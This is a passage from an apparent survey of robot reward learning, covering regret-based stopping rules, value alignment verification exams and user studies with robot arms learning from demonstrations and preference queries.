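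Detecting a poor fit is the easiest remedy, and Bobu and colleagues' study shows that it can prevent harm with real people. It works best when the robot considers few features and the person's input varies. A neural network can find some reward that explains almost any small set of answers, so a good fit is weak evidence that the reward is right. Correlated features can also make a simple model fit well when its reward is wrong. The check is therefore more informative when it finds a poor fit than when it finds a good one.

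Adding the missing feature solves the problem, but it takes work. In another simulation, Mehta and Losey tested a method that learns a missing feature from ten extra demonstrations before it learns the reward. When one feature was missing, their neural network still had lower regret than this method after 20 demonstrations and corrections in all three tasks. When every feature was available from the start, methods built on those features did at least as well as the network. Adding features just in case raises the number of answers needed, and irrelevant features can make a neural reward worse, as they did in Tien and colleagues' tests. Bobu and colleagues suggest the sensible compromise of starting with a simple model and switching to a richer one when nothing in the simple model fits. The quickest way to find the missing feature may often be to ask the person what the robot got wrong.

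Whether a wider prior helps depends on which possibilities it adds. In the example with the pushes, adding "height does not matter" made no difference, while adding a 1% chance that the woman cared about her distance from the cup was enough. Similarly, a model of the person that gives some probability to short-sightedness is useful if people are short-sighted, but the robot then needs more evidence to separate what they want from how they choose. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that found it difficult to learn people's biases from demonstrations without prior knowledge of those biases.

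A safe default limits the damage when the other remedies fail, but it has to be safe even when something the robot does not model matters. Ignoring a push that the robot cannot explain may be the wrong default, because the arm then continues with the plan that made the woman push it, and the cup keeps moving towards her. Stopping to ask is better here, and Bobu and colleagues recommend it when a person and a robot work on a task together. Mehta and Losey propose built-in limits on the arm's speed and on where it may go, whatever reward it has learned. They add that without such limits they cannot guarantee that their own robot will behave safely around people.

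## How a robot can check that it has asked enough

The numbers of questions given so far are minimums, or averages over many simulated people, but a robot learning from one particular person has to decide whether to ask again. It can estimate its regret from its posterior and stop asking once the estimate falls below a threshold that someone has set in advance. It has to estimate the regret because the true value depends on weights that only the person knows.

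### Four definitions of good enough

One option is to limit regret in every state. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a policy ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Here V(s) is the total reward the person can expect if the robot starts in state s, and V*(s) is the most that any policy could achieve from there. A robot fails this standard even if it does badly only in rarely visited states. But ε is an amount of reward, and comparisons mainly reveal the direction of the weight vector, so a limit of 1 has no definite meaning until someone fixes the vector's length.

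Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by dividing regret by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

normalised regret = (V* − V) / (V* − V_random)

The best policy scores 0 and the random one scores 1, whatever the scale or zero point of the reward. The values are averages over starting states, so a policy can score well and still do badly from a rare starting state. A given score also allows larger losses when random behaviour is worse. If an arm that moved at random would nearly always spill the coffee, a limit of 10% could still allow an occasional spill.

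Their other definition compares the robot with a baseline policy that someone already trusts:

improvement = (V − V_base) / V_base

Requiring a percentage improvement over a baseline permits any amount of regret if the baseline is poor. The percentage also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Going from 6 to 10 is an improvement of 67%, but if 94 is added to every reward, the same change goes from 100 to 104, an improvement of 4%. If the baseline's value is negative, a real improvement comes out as a negative percentage.

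The path example shows how far these measures can differ. Crossing the patch earns 10 if the ground is harmless and −20 if it is harmful. The detour earns 6, and staying at home earns 0. The random policy picks each of the three options with equal probability, and the trusted baseline is the detour.

| Measure | Detour, when the ground is harmless | Crossing, when the ground is harmful |
|---|---|---|
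| Regret | 4 | 26 |
| Normalised regret | 0.86 | 2.44 |
| Improvement over the detour | 0% | −433% |
| Reward compared with having no robot | +6 | −20 |

The detour scores almost as badly as a random choice on normalised regret, yet the person is better off with it than without a robot. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that measures based on the best policy, such as ε-value alignment, cannot separate a useful but imperfect robot from a harmful one. A random policy is not a dependable reference point either, because its effects depend on the setting. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that acts at random changes almost nothing, but in other settings random actions could be disastrous.

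They propose two other reference points. The baseline value V₀ is what the person gets if nobody deploys the robot. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the person wants. In Minecraft this might be a world of random blocks, or of empty air, where a player's city used to stand. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ V₀ − η × (V₀ − V⊥)

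A robot that knocks over a vase gets a value only slightly below V₀, so its η is close to 0. At η = 1, the robot has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. In the path example, V₀ is 0, so if V⊥ were −100, a reward of −20 would be catastrophic to degree 0.2.

This definition permits any amount of regret as long as the person is no worse off than without the robot. It also averages performance over the designer's uncertainty. At a 10% chance of harm, crossing has an expected reward of 7, so it does not count as catastrophic at all, even though one person in ten would be harmed. A designer who worries about that person needs a limit on the bad cases as well as on the average.

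### A stopping rule based on regret

Trinh and colleagues' rule sets such a limit. The designer picks a threshold for normalised regret, such as 0.3, and a confidence level α, such as 95%. The robot then repeats these steps:

1. It takes one more demonstration, updates its posterior and draws N sample reward functions from it.
2. It finds the best policy for the most probable reward function. This is the policy it would follow if it stopped now.
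3. For each sampled reward function, it computes the normalised regret of that policy. To do so it must also find the best policy for each sample.
4. It sorts the N regrets from lowest to highest.
5. It reads off the regret at position k, where k is Nα + 1.645 × √(Nα(1 − α)) − 0.5, rounded up.
6. If this regret is at or below the threshold, the robot stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

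The regret at position Nα is a plain estimate of the value at risk (VaR), but with a limited number of samples it can be too low by chance. Using the regret at position k instead gives about a 95% chance that the estimate is at least as high as the true VaR. With α = 95%, the robot uses the 961st regret instead of the 950th when it has 1,000 samples, and the 99th instead of the 95th when it has 100.

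The bound comes from Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They imagined a hospital robot that learns from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed and asks for more until its possible loss is within an allowed margin.

The calculation works for any posterior, including one from preference queries. In the two-reward example, choosing among trajectories A, B and C at random earns 1.6 on average under either reward, and the best trajectory earns 2, so the gap is 0.4. A has no regret under the laptop reward and a regret of 1 under the person reward, or 2.5 after normalising by the gap. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities, draws 1,000 samples and uses a threshold of 0.3.

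| Answers of A, with none of B | Samples with the person reward | 950th regret | 961st regret | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 119 | 2.5 | 2.5 | ask again |
| 3 | about 47 | 0 | 2.5 | ask again |
| 4 | about 18 | 0 | 0 | stop |

Without the correction, the robot would stop one answer earlier. When answers conflict, it continues until one reward function leads by four answers. This takes about eight questions on average and leaves a 2% chance of the wrong plan.

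The number of questions also depends on which plan the robot checks. Trajectory C has a normalised regret of 0.5 under both rewards. With a threshold of 0.5, a robot that checked C could stop without asking any questions, while one that checked the best plan for the most probable reward would still need a lead of four. Trinh and colleagues always checked the best plan for the most probable reward, but they note that the rule works with any policy. A robot that hedges with a plan like C may therefore need fewer answers to meet the same threshold.

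### How the rule performed in simulation

Trinh and colleagues first tested the bound on five-by-five grids with four features. The bound was high after one or two demonstrations, as it should be, and close to zero by five or six. In almost all the grids, the true regret did not exceed the bound. This held at confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99%.

Each demonstration here is a single action in a single cell rather than a complete trajectory, but six of them cover up to about a quarter of the grid.

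The main tests used four tasks. In two of them, a grid task and a driving task, the number of states was limited and each demonstration was again one action. In the other two, a spacecraft-landing game and a task where the robot had to avoid lava, each demonstration was a whole trajectory. Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the robot's policy has not changed over several demonstrations in a row. The second sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces all of those.

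The regret rule was much more accurate than waiting for the policy to stop changing, which often misjudged whether the policy was good enough. A policy can stop changing just because the last few demonstrations all showed the same thing. Waiting did need fewer demonstrations than the regret rule in the grid and driving tasks, with a median difference of 12%. The regret rule was about as accurate as setting demonstrations aside, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations in those two tasks. In the landing and lava tasks, it needed fewer than either alternative.

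These tests took more teaching than the small grid suggests. To show an improvement over a baseline, the robot needed demonstrations in about 67% of the states in the grid and driving tasks, and about six trajectories in the other two tasks. The regret version needed similar amounts. The simulated teacher picked states at random. Letting the robot instead ask about the state where its possible regret was highest reduced the share of states needed by about 13%.

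A small experiment replaced some of the demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The rule judged correctly more than 95% of the time until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Stopping too early is the more dangerous mistake, and the rate of that mistake stayed below 5% only until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. As this share rose, the number of demonstrations the robot asked for varied by only about 6%, with no clear trend, so a user could not rely on the robot to ask for more help when the teaching was poor.

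### Why older guarantees need so many demonstrations

Earlier methods also guaranteed low regret with 95% confidence. Trinh and colleagues calculated how many demonstrations the methods of Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Syed and Schapire (2007) would need in a common set of grids.

| Threshold for normalised regret | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64,963 | 146,166 |
| 0.3 | 180,451 | 406,014 |
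| 0.1 | 1,624,056 | 3,654,126 |

The older bounds rely on an estimate of how much of each feature the demonstrator collects and on statistical inequalities that hold in the worst case. The estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the threshold takes four times as many demonstrations.

They also protect against reward functions that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Brown and Niekum derive a simple bound that shows this. If the sizes of the weights add up to 1, the largest possible loss is the largest difference in any one feature between the demonstrator's behaviour and the robot's. Suppose the coffee arm's path differs from the demonstrator's by 0.2 in distance from the laptop and by 3 in height. The bound is then 3, the loss if the demonstrator cared only about height, even if their demonstrations all suggest that they hardly care about it. The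 VaR bound gives such a reward function only its small posterior probability.

The older bounds are not directly comparable with Trinh and colleagues' rule, because they need neither a prior nor a model of how a noisy demonstrator chooses. The rule needs so few demonstrations because it assumes both, and its guarantee may fail if either assumption is wrong.

### Eleven people teach a grid robot and a car

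Trinh and colleagues then recruited 11 people on a university campus to teach through an online interface. Each person taught a grid robot and a simulated car under all three stopping rules, without knowing which rule was in use. In the grid, participants taught a reward function that the researchers gave them. For the car, participants designed their own by setting weights on the lanes, collisions and a patch of dirt. When the robot announced that it had seen enough, they looked at its policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they wanted.

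| Stopping rule | Share of states needed, grid | Rating, grid | Share of states needed, car | Rating, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret below 0.3 with 95% confidence | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy has stopped changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Policy reproduces demonstrations set aside | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both tasks. Its average ratings were higher, but not significantly (p between 0.05 and 0.1). With 11 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in satisfaction, so it is stronger evidence that the rule saves effort than that people prefer the result.

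People also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teacher at the same threshold, probably because they chose informative states instead of random ones. On average, 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, even though in the driving task they were following a reward function they had written themselves. Both figures are below the 20% at which early stopping became a problem in simulation.

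### The same idea with comparisons

These results are all measured in demonstrations, and they cannot be converted into numbers of preference queries because each answer compares only two options. No published study appears to have tested exactly this rule with comparisons, though several come close.

Two of them computed a VaR bound from a posterior learned from preferences, but used it to judge policies rather than to decide when to stop. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) scores a policy under every sampled weight vector, sorts the scores and takes a low quantile. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) shows why this helps. A policy that did nothing had a high expected return under the learned posterior, because small rewards at every moment add up over a long run. But its 5% VaR was much lower than that of a policy that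 averaged only 2 points. A robot that checked only its expected return might have stopped learning at that point.

*Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback* (2021) describes a stopping rule for comparisons that does not use a posterior. The program builds a confidence set, a region that contains the true weights with a chosen probability. It stops when one option is best under every weight vector in the region, that is, when the region lies inside that option's consistent reward set. Because the rule certifies the best option, the program may ask many questions to separate two nearly equal options, even though either would do.

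A tolerance for small losses avoids this. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) tests such a tolerance in simulated choices from a list of alternatives. In each comparison, the user states how many times better one alternative is than another. The program then computes the posterior probability that each rival beats the current leader by more than 5%. It stops asking when these probabilities add up to 10% or less. Adding them overstates the risk when several rivals are close, so the program tends to ask more questions than the 10% limit requires.

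With n alternatives, the program could ask up to 2n questions after an initial set, and the stopping rule saved 11% to 36% of them. For 15 alternatives, that would be about 3 to 11 of 30 questions. Among the runs that the rule stopped, at most 9.5% lost more than the tolerance, just under the 10% the rule allows. This is the most direct evidence that a limit on loss can end a series of comparisons at a sensible time. But the questions asked for ratios, which carry more information than a choice between two trajectories. The programs also picked from a short list, whereas a robot's planner searches for whatever scores highest.

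Trinh and colleagues' rule would take little extra computation for a robot with a fixed list of trajectories, like the coffee arm. A table of every trajectory's reward under every sampled weight vector is enough to compute all the regrets. Unlike the rule by Bıyık and colleagues, which stops when the robot would learn too little from another question to justify asking it, Trinh and colleagues' rule could stop while the robot still has a lot to learn about the weights.

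### A short exam for a robot that has already learned

A person may instead want to check a robot that somebody else has trained. Brown and colleagues designed value alignment verification for this case, and they compare it to a driving test. A program works out a short list of questions once, and a person can then use it to test any robot.

The test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it follows a best policy for its own reward function, and that this reward is linear in the same features as the person's. The program starts from the person's weights and finds the best policy. In each state it takes a best action a and a worse action b, and computes the feature totals Φ that the robot can expect after each. A robot with weights w′ that agrees about this pair satisfies

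w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

Each such condition defines a half-space of weights. If the robot's weights lie in all of these half-spaces, every policy it might consider best is also best for the person. The inequality has to be strict because a robot whose weights are all zero would satisfy the version with "≥" in every state, but it would be indifferent between all policies and might do anything. Many of the conditions follow from others, and the program uses linear programming to remove the redundant ones.

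If the robot can report its weights, the tester needs only one query. Otherwise, the tester can ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers. In the two-reward example, someone with weights (0.5, 0.5) wants trajectory C, so the tester asks whether the robot prefers C to A and whether it prefers C to B. A robot with weights (0.79, 0.21) passes, and one with (0.81, 0.19) fails the first question. In a larger example, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal with a reward of 50. Each step on land has a reward of −1, and each step in water has a reward of −50. The tester again needs only two questions, which check whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering on land and whether it prefers land to water.

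Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can only watch what the robot does cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of observations, because a robot that sometimes acts at random may happen to choose correctly every time. For example, a robot that makes the wrong choice 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 checks without an error.

They also prove that two environments are enough to check ε-value alignment across every task with the same states and reward function, including tasks the robot has not yet met. This holds even if the actions and their effects change, but the tester must be able to build the two environments artificially and see the robot's whole policy in each. In both, the robot can either stay where it is or accept a gamble between the person's best and worst states. If the person values a state at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the allowed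 error is 0.05, the robot should stay when the gamble has a 55% chance of the best state and accept it when the chance is 65%. A robot that does both must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester needs this pair of choices for nearly every state, so the two environments can still involve hundreds of choices.

### Building the exam from a person's answers

Most people cannot write down their reward weights, so Brown and colleagues also built the exam from answers to preference questions and tried it on a simulated car. The program asks the person a series of these questions and estimates the weights from the answers. It then drops duplicate questions, questions where the two trajectories have nearly equal estimated reward, and questions whose answers follow from the rest. The remaining questions are the exam, and the robot passes if it gives the same answers as the person.

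The researchers built exams from 10, 25, 50 or 100 answers given by simulated people. They counted a candidate reward function as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000. Accuracy rose with the number of answers, but there was little gain beyond 50. The best exams classified every candidate correctly, and one of these had only six questions left from an original 100, so taking an exam can be much quicker than writing it. These results show that a short exam can stand in for a long one, but the researchers did not measure how well the car would drive.

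A pilot with human answers gives weak evidence that the method works with people. It reached an accuracy of 72%, while guessing would score about 50%, because the researchers had aimed for roughly equal numbers of aligned and misaligned candidates. The researchers supplied the answers themselves and judged each candidate reward by looking at one trajectory that was optimal under it. They concede that this does not test the reward in situations that a sensible car rarely gets into. The 72% is also the best result over a range of thresholds for dropping pairs that were too close.

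Wrong answers may explain part of the drop. If the person answers 15 questions and is right 95% of the time, there is a 54% chance that at least one answer is wrong, and a robot with the correct weights will fail any exam that includes a wrong answer. Dropping the close pairs helps because people make most of their mistakes on them. The many questions that compare two poor trajectories may also contribute, because a robot can plan perfectly and still rank these trajectories differently from the person. When Brown and colleagues added randomly generated questions, the exam became so strict that almost no reward function passed.

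### What the guarantees depend on

Both the stopping rule and the exam assume that the robot's features include the ones the person cares about. Under Trinh and colleagues' rule, the arm whose only feature was height, and which misread a woman's pushes, would compute a bound of zero and report that it had learned enough. An exam can miss the same problem, since a robot may agree with her answer to every question about height and still carry the cup past her face.

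An incorrect choice model makes the robot stop asking too soon or too late. In the two-reward example, the robot stops at a lead of four and calculates a 2% chance of error. If the person is right 62% of the time instead of the assumed 73%, the actual chance of error is 12%. Trinh and colleagues suggest measuring how reliable a demonstrator is before teaching starts.

The robot also needs an accurate model of its surroundings and a good planner. To compute regret, it must find the best plan under every sampled reward function. If the planner misses that plan, the robot underestimates its regret and may stop asking questions too soon. This is a greater risk for an arm with continuous motion than for a small grid. The bound applies only to the task the robot analysed. When someone moves the laptop, the robot can recompute the bound from the same posterior, and it needs to ask again only if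 the new bound is too high.

The samples must also represent the posterior. The correction in step 5 treats them as independent, but the usual sampling method produces each one by slightly changing the last, so 1,000 samples may be only as informative as far fewer independent ones. The correction also can't account for plausible reward functions that the sampler never visits. The overconfident approximation AVRIL, for example, would have produced bounds that were much too low. Drawing new samples after every demonstration is also slow, which Trinh and colleagues list as a limitation.

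Even when all of this holds, the confidence level is an average over the people the prior describes. Suppose 95% of people care about the laptop, 5% care about their own distance from the cup, and the robot's prior matches these figures. The robot now stops after a single answer of A. Only about 2% of all users end up with the wrong plan, as intended, but 37% of those who care about their own distance do.

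## Studies with people and real robots

When real people answer the questions, researchers don't know the true reward. Some tell participants what to want and score the robot against that assigned reward. Others ask participants to rate the robot's behaviour.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Suppose someone shows the coffee arm ten times how to carry a cup. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies from 10 to 60 centimetres. The person may not mind how close it gets, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to notice. A robot that assumes the demonstrations accurately reflect the person's preferences will learn to give the laptop little weight.

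Merker and colleagues built a robot that asks about the features that earlier teaching covered poorly. It identifies these features with a method from a previous study by the same group. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observed in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that a feature tends to vary little between demonstrations if the person deliberately controls it, and a lot if they neglect it. Their program judges how much variation counts as a lot by comparing it with simulated trajectories that either pursue the feature or ignore it. Irrelevant features, such as the distance from an apple, also vary a lot, so a language model first screens them out.

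The standard method, from Bıyık and colleagues, starts with the posterior that the demonstrations leave behind and picks questions by information gain. If that posterior is confidently wrong about a neglected feature, the robot spends its first questions undoing the mistake. Merker and colleagues therefore rebuild the starting distribution feature by feature:

- For features that the demonstrations taught well, the robot keeps what it learned.
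- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally likely.
- For features that the language model judged irrelevant, it assumes a weight close to zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so information gain leads the robot to ask about them.

The simulations used the coffee scene and a similar one in which the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the four relevant features. Across the two scenes, there were 20 combinations of scene and ignored features. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set.

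On average, the rebuilt prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard one after 5 questions and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had reflected neither the distance from the person nor where the utensil pointed. A version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero gained less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence. But when the program wrongly flagged a feature that the demonstrations had taught well, it discarded good evidence, so the robot scored lower at first and had to relearn the feature from the answers.

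### Why a hint helps at first and can hurt later

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. Simulated people who received this hint ignored every other feature. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the score peaked after a few questions and then fell.

Merker and colleagues attribute the fall to the weight vector's maximum length of 1. Suppose someone cares equally about the cup's distance from the laptop and its distance from themselves, but the demonstrations taught only the first. The hint directs every answer to the second. If all the answers agree, a larger weight on the second always fits them slightly better, so the estimate of that weight keeps growing. As it approaches 1, the length limit forces the weight on the laptop distance towards zero.

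| Stage in this example | Weight on laptop | Weight on person | Weight alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the demonstrations | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| After a few directed answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| After many directed answers | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

More answers of the same kind cannot correct this, because none of them shows how the person trades one distance against the other. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the hint as the robot learns, but they have not tested it. When the demonstrations had left out two features, the robot with hints did about as well as the one without.

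### Twelve people and eighty questions each

Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas on 12 people with an average age of 24. The participants watched pairs of simulated coffee trajectories on a screen and clicked the one they preferred. Each person tried four versions, which used either the standard or the rebuilt prior, with or without a hint. Every version had two tasks of ten questions. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher that ignored the distance from the laptop in one task and from the person in the other.

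After ten questions, the prior and the hint had each improved the recovered reward (p < 0.001 for both), and using them together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Neither was clearly better than the other when used alone. People found questions with a hint easier to answer and rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with 25 without one, but they did not reliably prefer the versions with hints. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, and another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features.

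The hint worked better with people than the simulations suggested. In simulation, adding it to the standard prior eventually gave a lower score than leaving it out, but with people it still helped after ten questions. One likely reason is that the simulated person considered all four features without help, which real people find difficult. People may also have still paid some attention to the other features after reading the hint.

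The study made the robot's job easier in two ways. The researchers told participants the four objectives (keep the mug upright, low, away from the laptop and away from the person) before each version and showed them three good trajectories. They also gave the robot the true list of neglected features instead of its own diagnosis. An everyday user might not have such objectives in mind, and a robot that relied on its own diagnosis would sometimes direct them to the wrong feature.

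Merker and colleagues ran a hardware demonstration with an assigned reward, in which a Franka arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The learning took place offline, and the arm ran only the selected trajectories. After ten questions, the robot with the rebuilt prior kept the knife away from both the cat and the stove, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. With the standard prior, the knife passed much closer to the cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat, and closer to the stove when they had neglected the stove. The two priors led to similar behaviour when the neglected feature was blade direction, partly because the available trajectories varied so much in direction that informative comparisons were easy to find.

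Even with a correct weight on the stove feature, the gripper could have passed close to the stove's edge and still scored well, because the feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop.

### Guiding a real arm by hand

In their earlier study, Merker and colleagues asked for more demonstrations instead of comparisons. Twelve people guided a real Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug, with the same four objectives. For each of two tasks they gave three demonstrations, which the researchers added to a fixed set that had neglected one feature. Each participant tried three versions. In one the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first carried out its current plan, and in the third it named the feature it was unsure about. It always named the correct feature.

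| What the robot did before asking | How it used the new demonstrations | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | same as the old ones | −0.018 |
| Showed its current plan | same as the old ones | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | same as the old ones | −0.017 |
| Named the feature | mainly as evidence about that feature | +0.021 |

Extra teaching made the learned reward slightly worse unless the robot also changed how it interpreted the demonstrations. In the last row, it relied on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three versions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature still matters because otherwise the robot has no good reason to assume that the person was attending to it. The gain was only about 2% of the range of rewards in the test set.

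People who heard the feature named mostly said they concentrated on it, while those who watched the robot's plan often misjudged what was wrong. They did not find any version less work than another. Five liked the named feature best, five preferred to see the plan, and two preferred neither kind of help. One who preferred the plan found it easier to adjust an existing path slightly than to start afresh.

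Across the two studies, participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was also lower for questions, but the difference was not significant. Different people took part in each study, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much effort questions save.

### One demonstration, then fifteen questions

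Palan and colleagues compared two ways to train a Fetch robot's arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. The robot learned either from five demonstrations or from one demonstration and 15 preference queries. The researchers chose these amounts so that both methods would reach about the same weight alignment with a simulated user.

Fifteen real participants each taught two robots, one trained with questions and one trained only on demonstrations, then watched each carry out three trajectories in a new layout. They judged that the robot trained with questions did the task better, and they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, which hurts a robot that learns only from demonstrations. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations also overvalued avoiding the block, as described earlier.

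Overall, participants did not find the questions easier than the demonstrations. One participant found the questions hard to interpret and wanted the robot to point out, for example, which trajectory avoided collisions better. The hints in Merker and colleagues' later study address much the same complaint.

In simulation, robots needed far fewer questions when they started with one demonstration. With one demonstration and 10 questions, a robot reached a level of alignment that, without a demonstration, took 20 questions for the arm, 30 for a car and 35 for a spacecraft. Two more demonstrations did not always help. They slowed learning for the arm, because the demonstrations were poor and the robot became more confident in the wrong weights.

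Bıyık and colleagues also proved that the robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations before asking questions. It can then use the demonstrations to choose its questions, while their model assumes that answering questions first wouldn't change what the person demonstrates. That may not hold in practice, since someone who has just answered 15 questions may have a clearer idea of what they want to demonstrate.

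### Answers on a slider

Wilde and colleagues tried to learn more from each answer by replacing the choice with a slider that shows how strongly the person prefers one trajectory. In the earlier example, trajectories A, B and C have features (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.8, 1.8). Suppose the weights add up to 1. If someone picks A over B, the robot learns only that the first weight is above 0.5. Now suppose they set a slider halfway towards A, where the end of the slider stands for the largest difference in reward between any two of the three trajectories. Only the weights (0.6, 0.4) fit this answer. They make A's reward 0.2 higher than B's, which is half the largest difference, the 0.4 between C and B.

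People do not place sliders this precisely. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues assumed a typical error of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in their main simulations. With an error of 0.35, the halfway answer fits any first weight from about 0.52 to 0.72, which is still more informative than knowing only that the weight is above 0.5.

In two online experiments, with 18 and 14 people, participants watched videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink. Five factors could matter to them: which of three drinks it served, how a pan was turned, whether the drink went over or behind the pan, how high it went, and how fast. Participants first wrote down what they wanted on each factor, to help them answer consistently. They then answered ten questions with a slider and ten by choosing between A, B and "about equal". For each method, they rated the trajectory that scored highest, out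 of 120, under the reward learned from their answers.

Rewards learned from the slider were better at predicting ten further answers (p < 0.001), but those were also slider answers, which may have favoured the slider. Ratings of the final trajectories showed no significant difference. This is compatible with the better predictions, because with only 120 trajectories to choose from, a more accurate estimate may well lead to the same choice. People also found the slider harder to use.

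In the first experiment, slider questions chosen by information gain led to better predictions than random ones (p < 0.001) and somewhat better ratings (p ≈ 0.05). This supports active querying more strongly than the grid-world results of Chen and colleagues did, perhaps because the five factors covered most of what people cared about.

### Practice on related tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) first trained a neural network on related tasks so that it would need fewer human answers on a new one. They used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that can fit a new task after a few small adjustments. Whenever new answers arrive, the network returns to these weights and adapts again to all the answers so far.

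In simulated manipulation tasks with error-free answers, this method generally matched PEBBLE, an earlier method, using a twentieth as many questions. PEBBLE needed 25,000 questions to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250. The preparation also used 1.5 million computer-labelled comparisons from ten other tasks. The method therefore depends on having related tasks for which answers take almost no effort to obtain.

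The first tests with human answers relied on one expert who knew the simulated tasks well, but even this person found many of the questions hard. The program picked pairs of clips on which several versions of the reward network disagreed, and the two clips often looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh added a button for skipping a question, mixed in more random questions, and let the robot train for longer between rounds so that its behaviour would better reflect the answers.

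With these changes, the pre-trained robot learned better than PEBBLE on two simple tasks with a hidden goal, and PEBBLE failed completely at closing a window. On the two manipulation tasks, the expert found the pre-trained robot's questions easier to answer, probably because it handled objects early on and its clips were easier to tell apart. The pre-trained robot was less successful at closing a door, where PEBBLE made progress, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it, while the pre-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. The expert spent between 22 minutes and an hour on each task, training four robots at once.

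Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, tried one of the simple tasks, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a hidden goal. Each gave 48 answers per robot. Pre-training helped for all four users, but performance fell when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. Four users are too few to locate this threshold precisely, but the person in the two-reward example, who is right 73% of the time, would be just below it.

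Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method on a real Franka arm, separately from the experiments with human answers. They trained the robot in simulation to reach for a point or push a block, then measured how far the real arm or block ended up from the goal.

| Task | Average miss with pre-training | Average miss with PEBBLE | Distance that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
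| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

Pre-training came closer to the target every time, but the average miss was always larger than the researchers' limit for success. Part of this error comes from moving from simulation to the real world. For example, both methods did much better at the second pushing goal, probably because the cameras tracked the block more accurately on that side of the table.

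### Small samples and unmeasured harm

Most of these studies had between 12 and 18 participants, and the studies of stopping rules and physical corrections described earlier were no larger. That can be enough people to detect a consistent benefit, because each participant tried every version and differences between people largely cancel out, but it is too few to detect rare failures reliably. If a method goes badly wrong for one person in ten, there is a 28% chance that it will do so for nobody in a study of 12. Participants also tended to know more about robots than most users would. Six of the 15 in Palan and colleagues' study had worked with robots before, as had all four of Hejna and Sadigh's users.

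An assigned reward gives researchers an exact score, but it leaves out the difficulty of working out what one wants. A participant in the coffee study who didn't mind the cup passing near the laptop, and answered honestly, would have counted as making mistakes. Merker and colleagues also based the score on the 20 trajectories that the learned reward rated highest among 10,000 test trajectories with many different starts and goals. Easy journeys could therefore raise the score, although a robot in a kitchen has to make whatever journey it is given.

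Ratings reflect what people want, but participants based them on one to three trajectories. Even three good trajectories don't show what the robot would do if the block were closer or the person leaned over the table.

None of these studies compared a cautious planning rule, such as CVaR or minimax regret, with planning for a single estimate, so the case for cautious planning still rests on theory and simulation. Cautious planning may make a robot arm safer, but if the arm takes a wide detour around anything whose reward is uncertain, its owner may get annoyed enough to switch it off.

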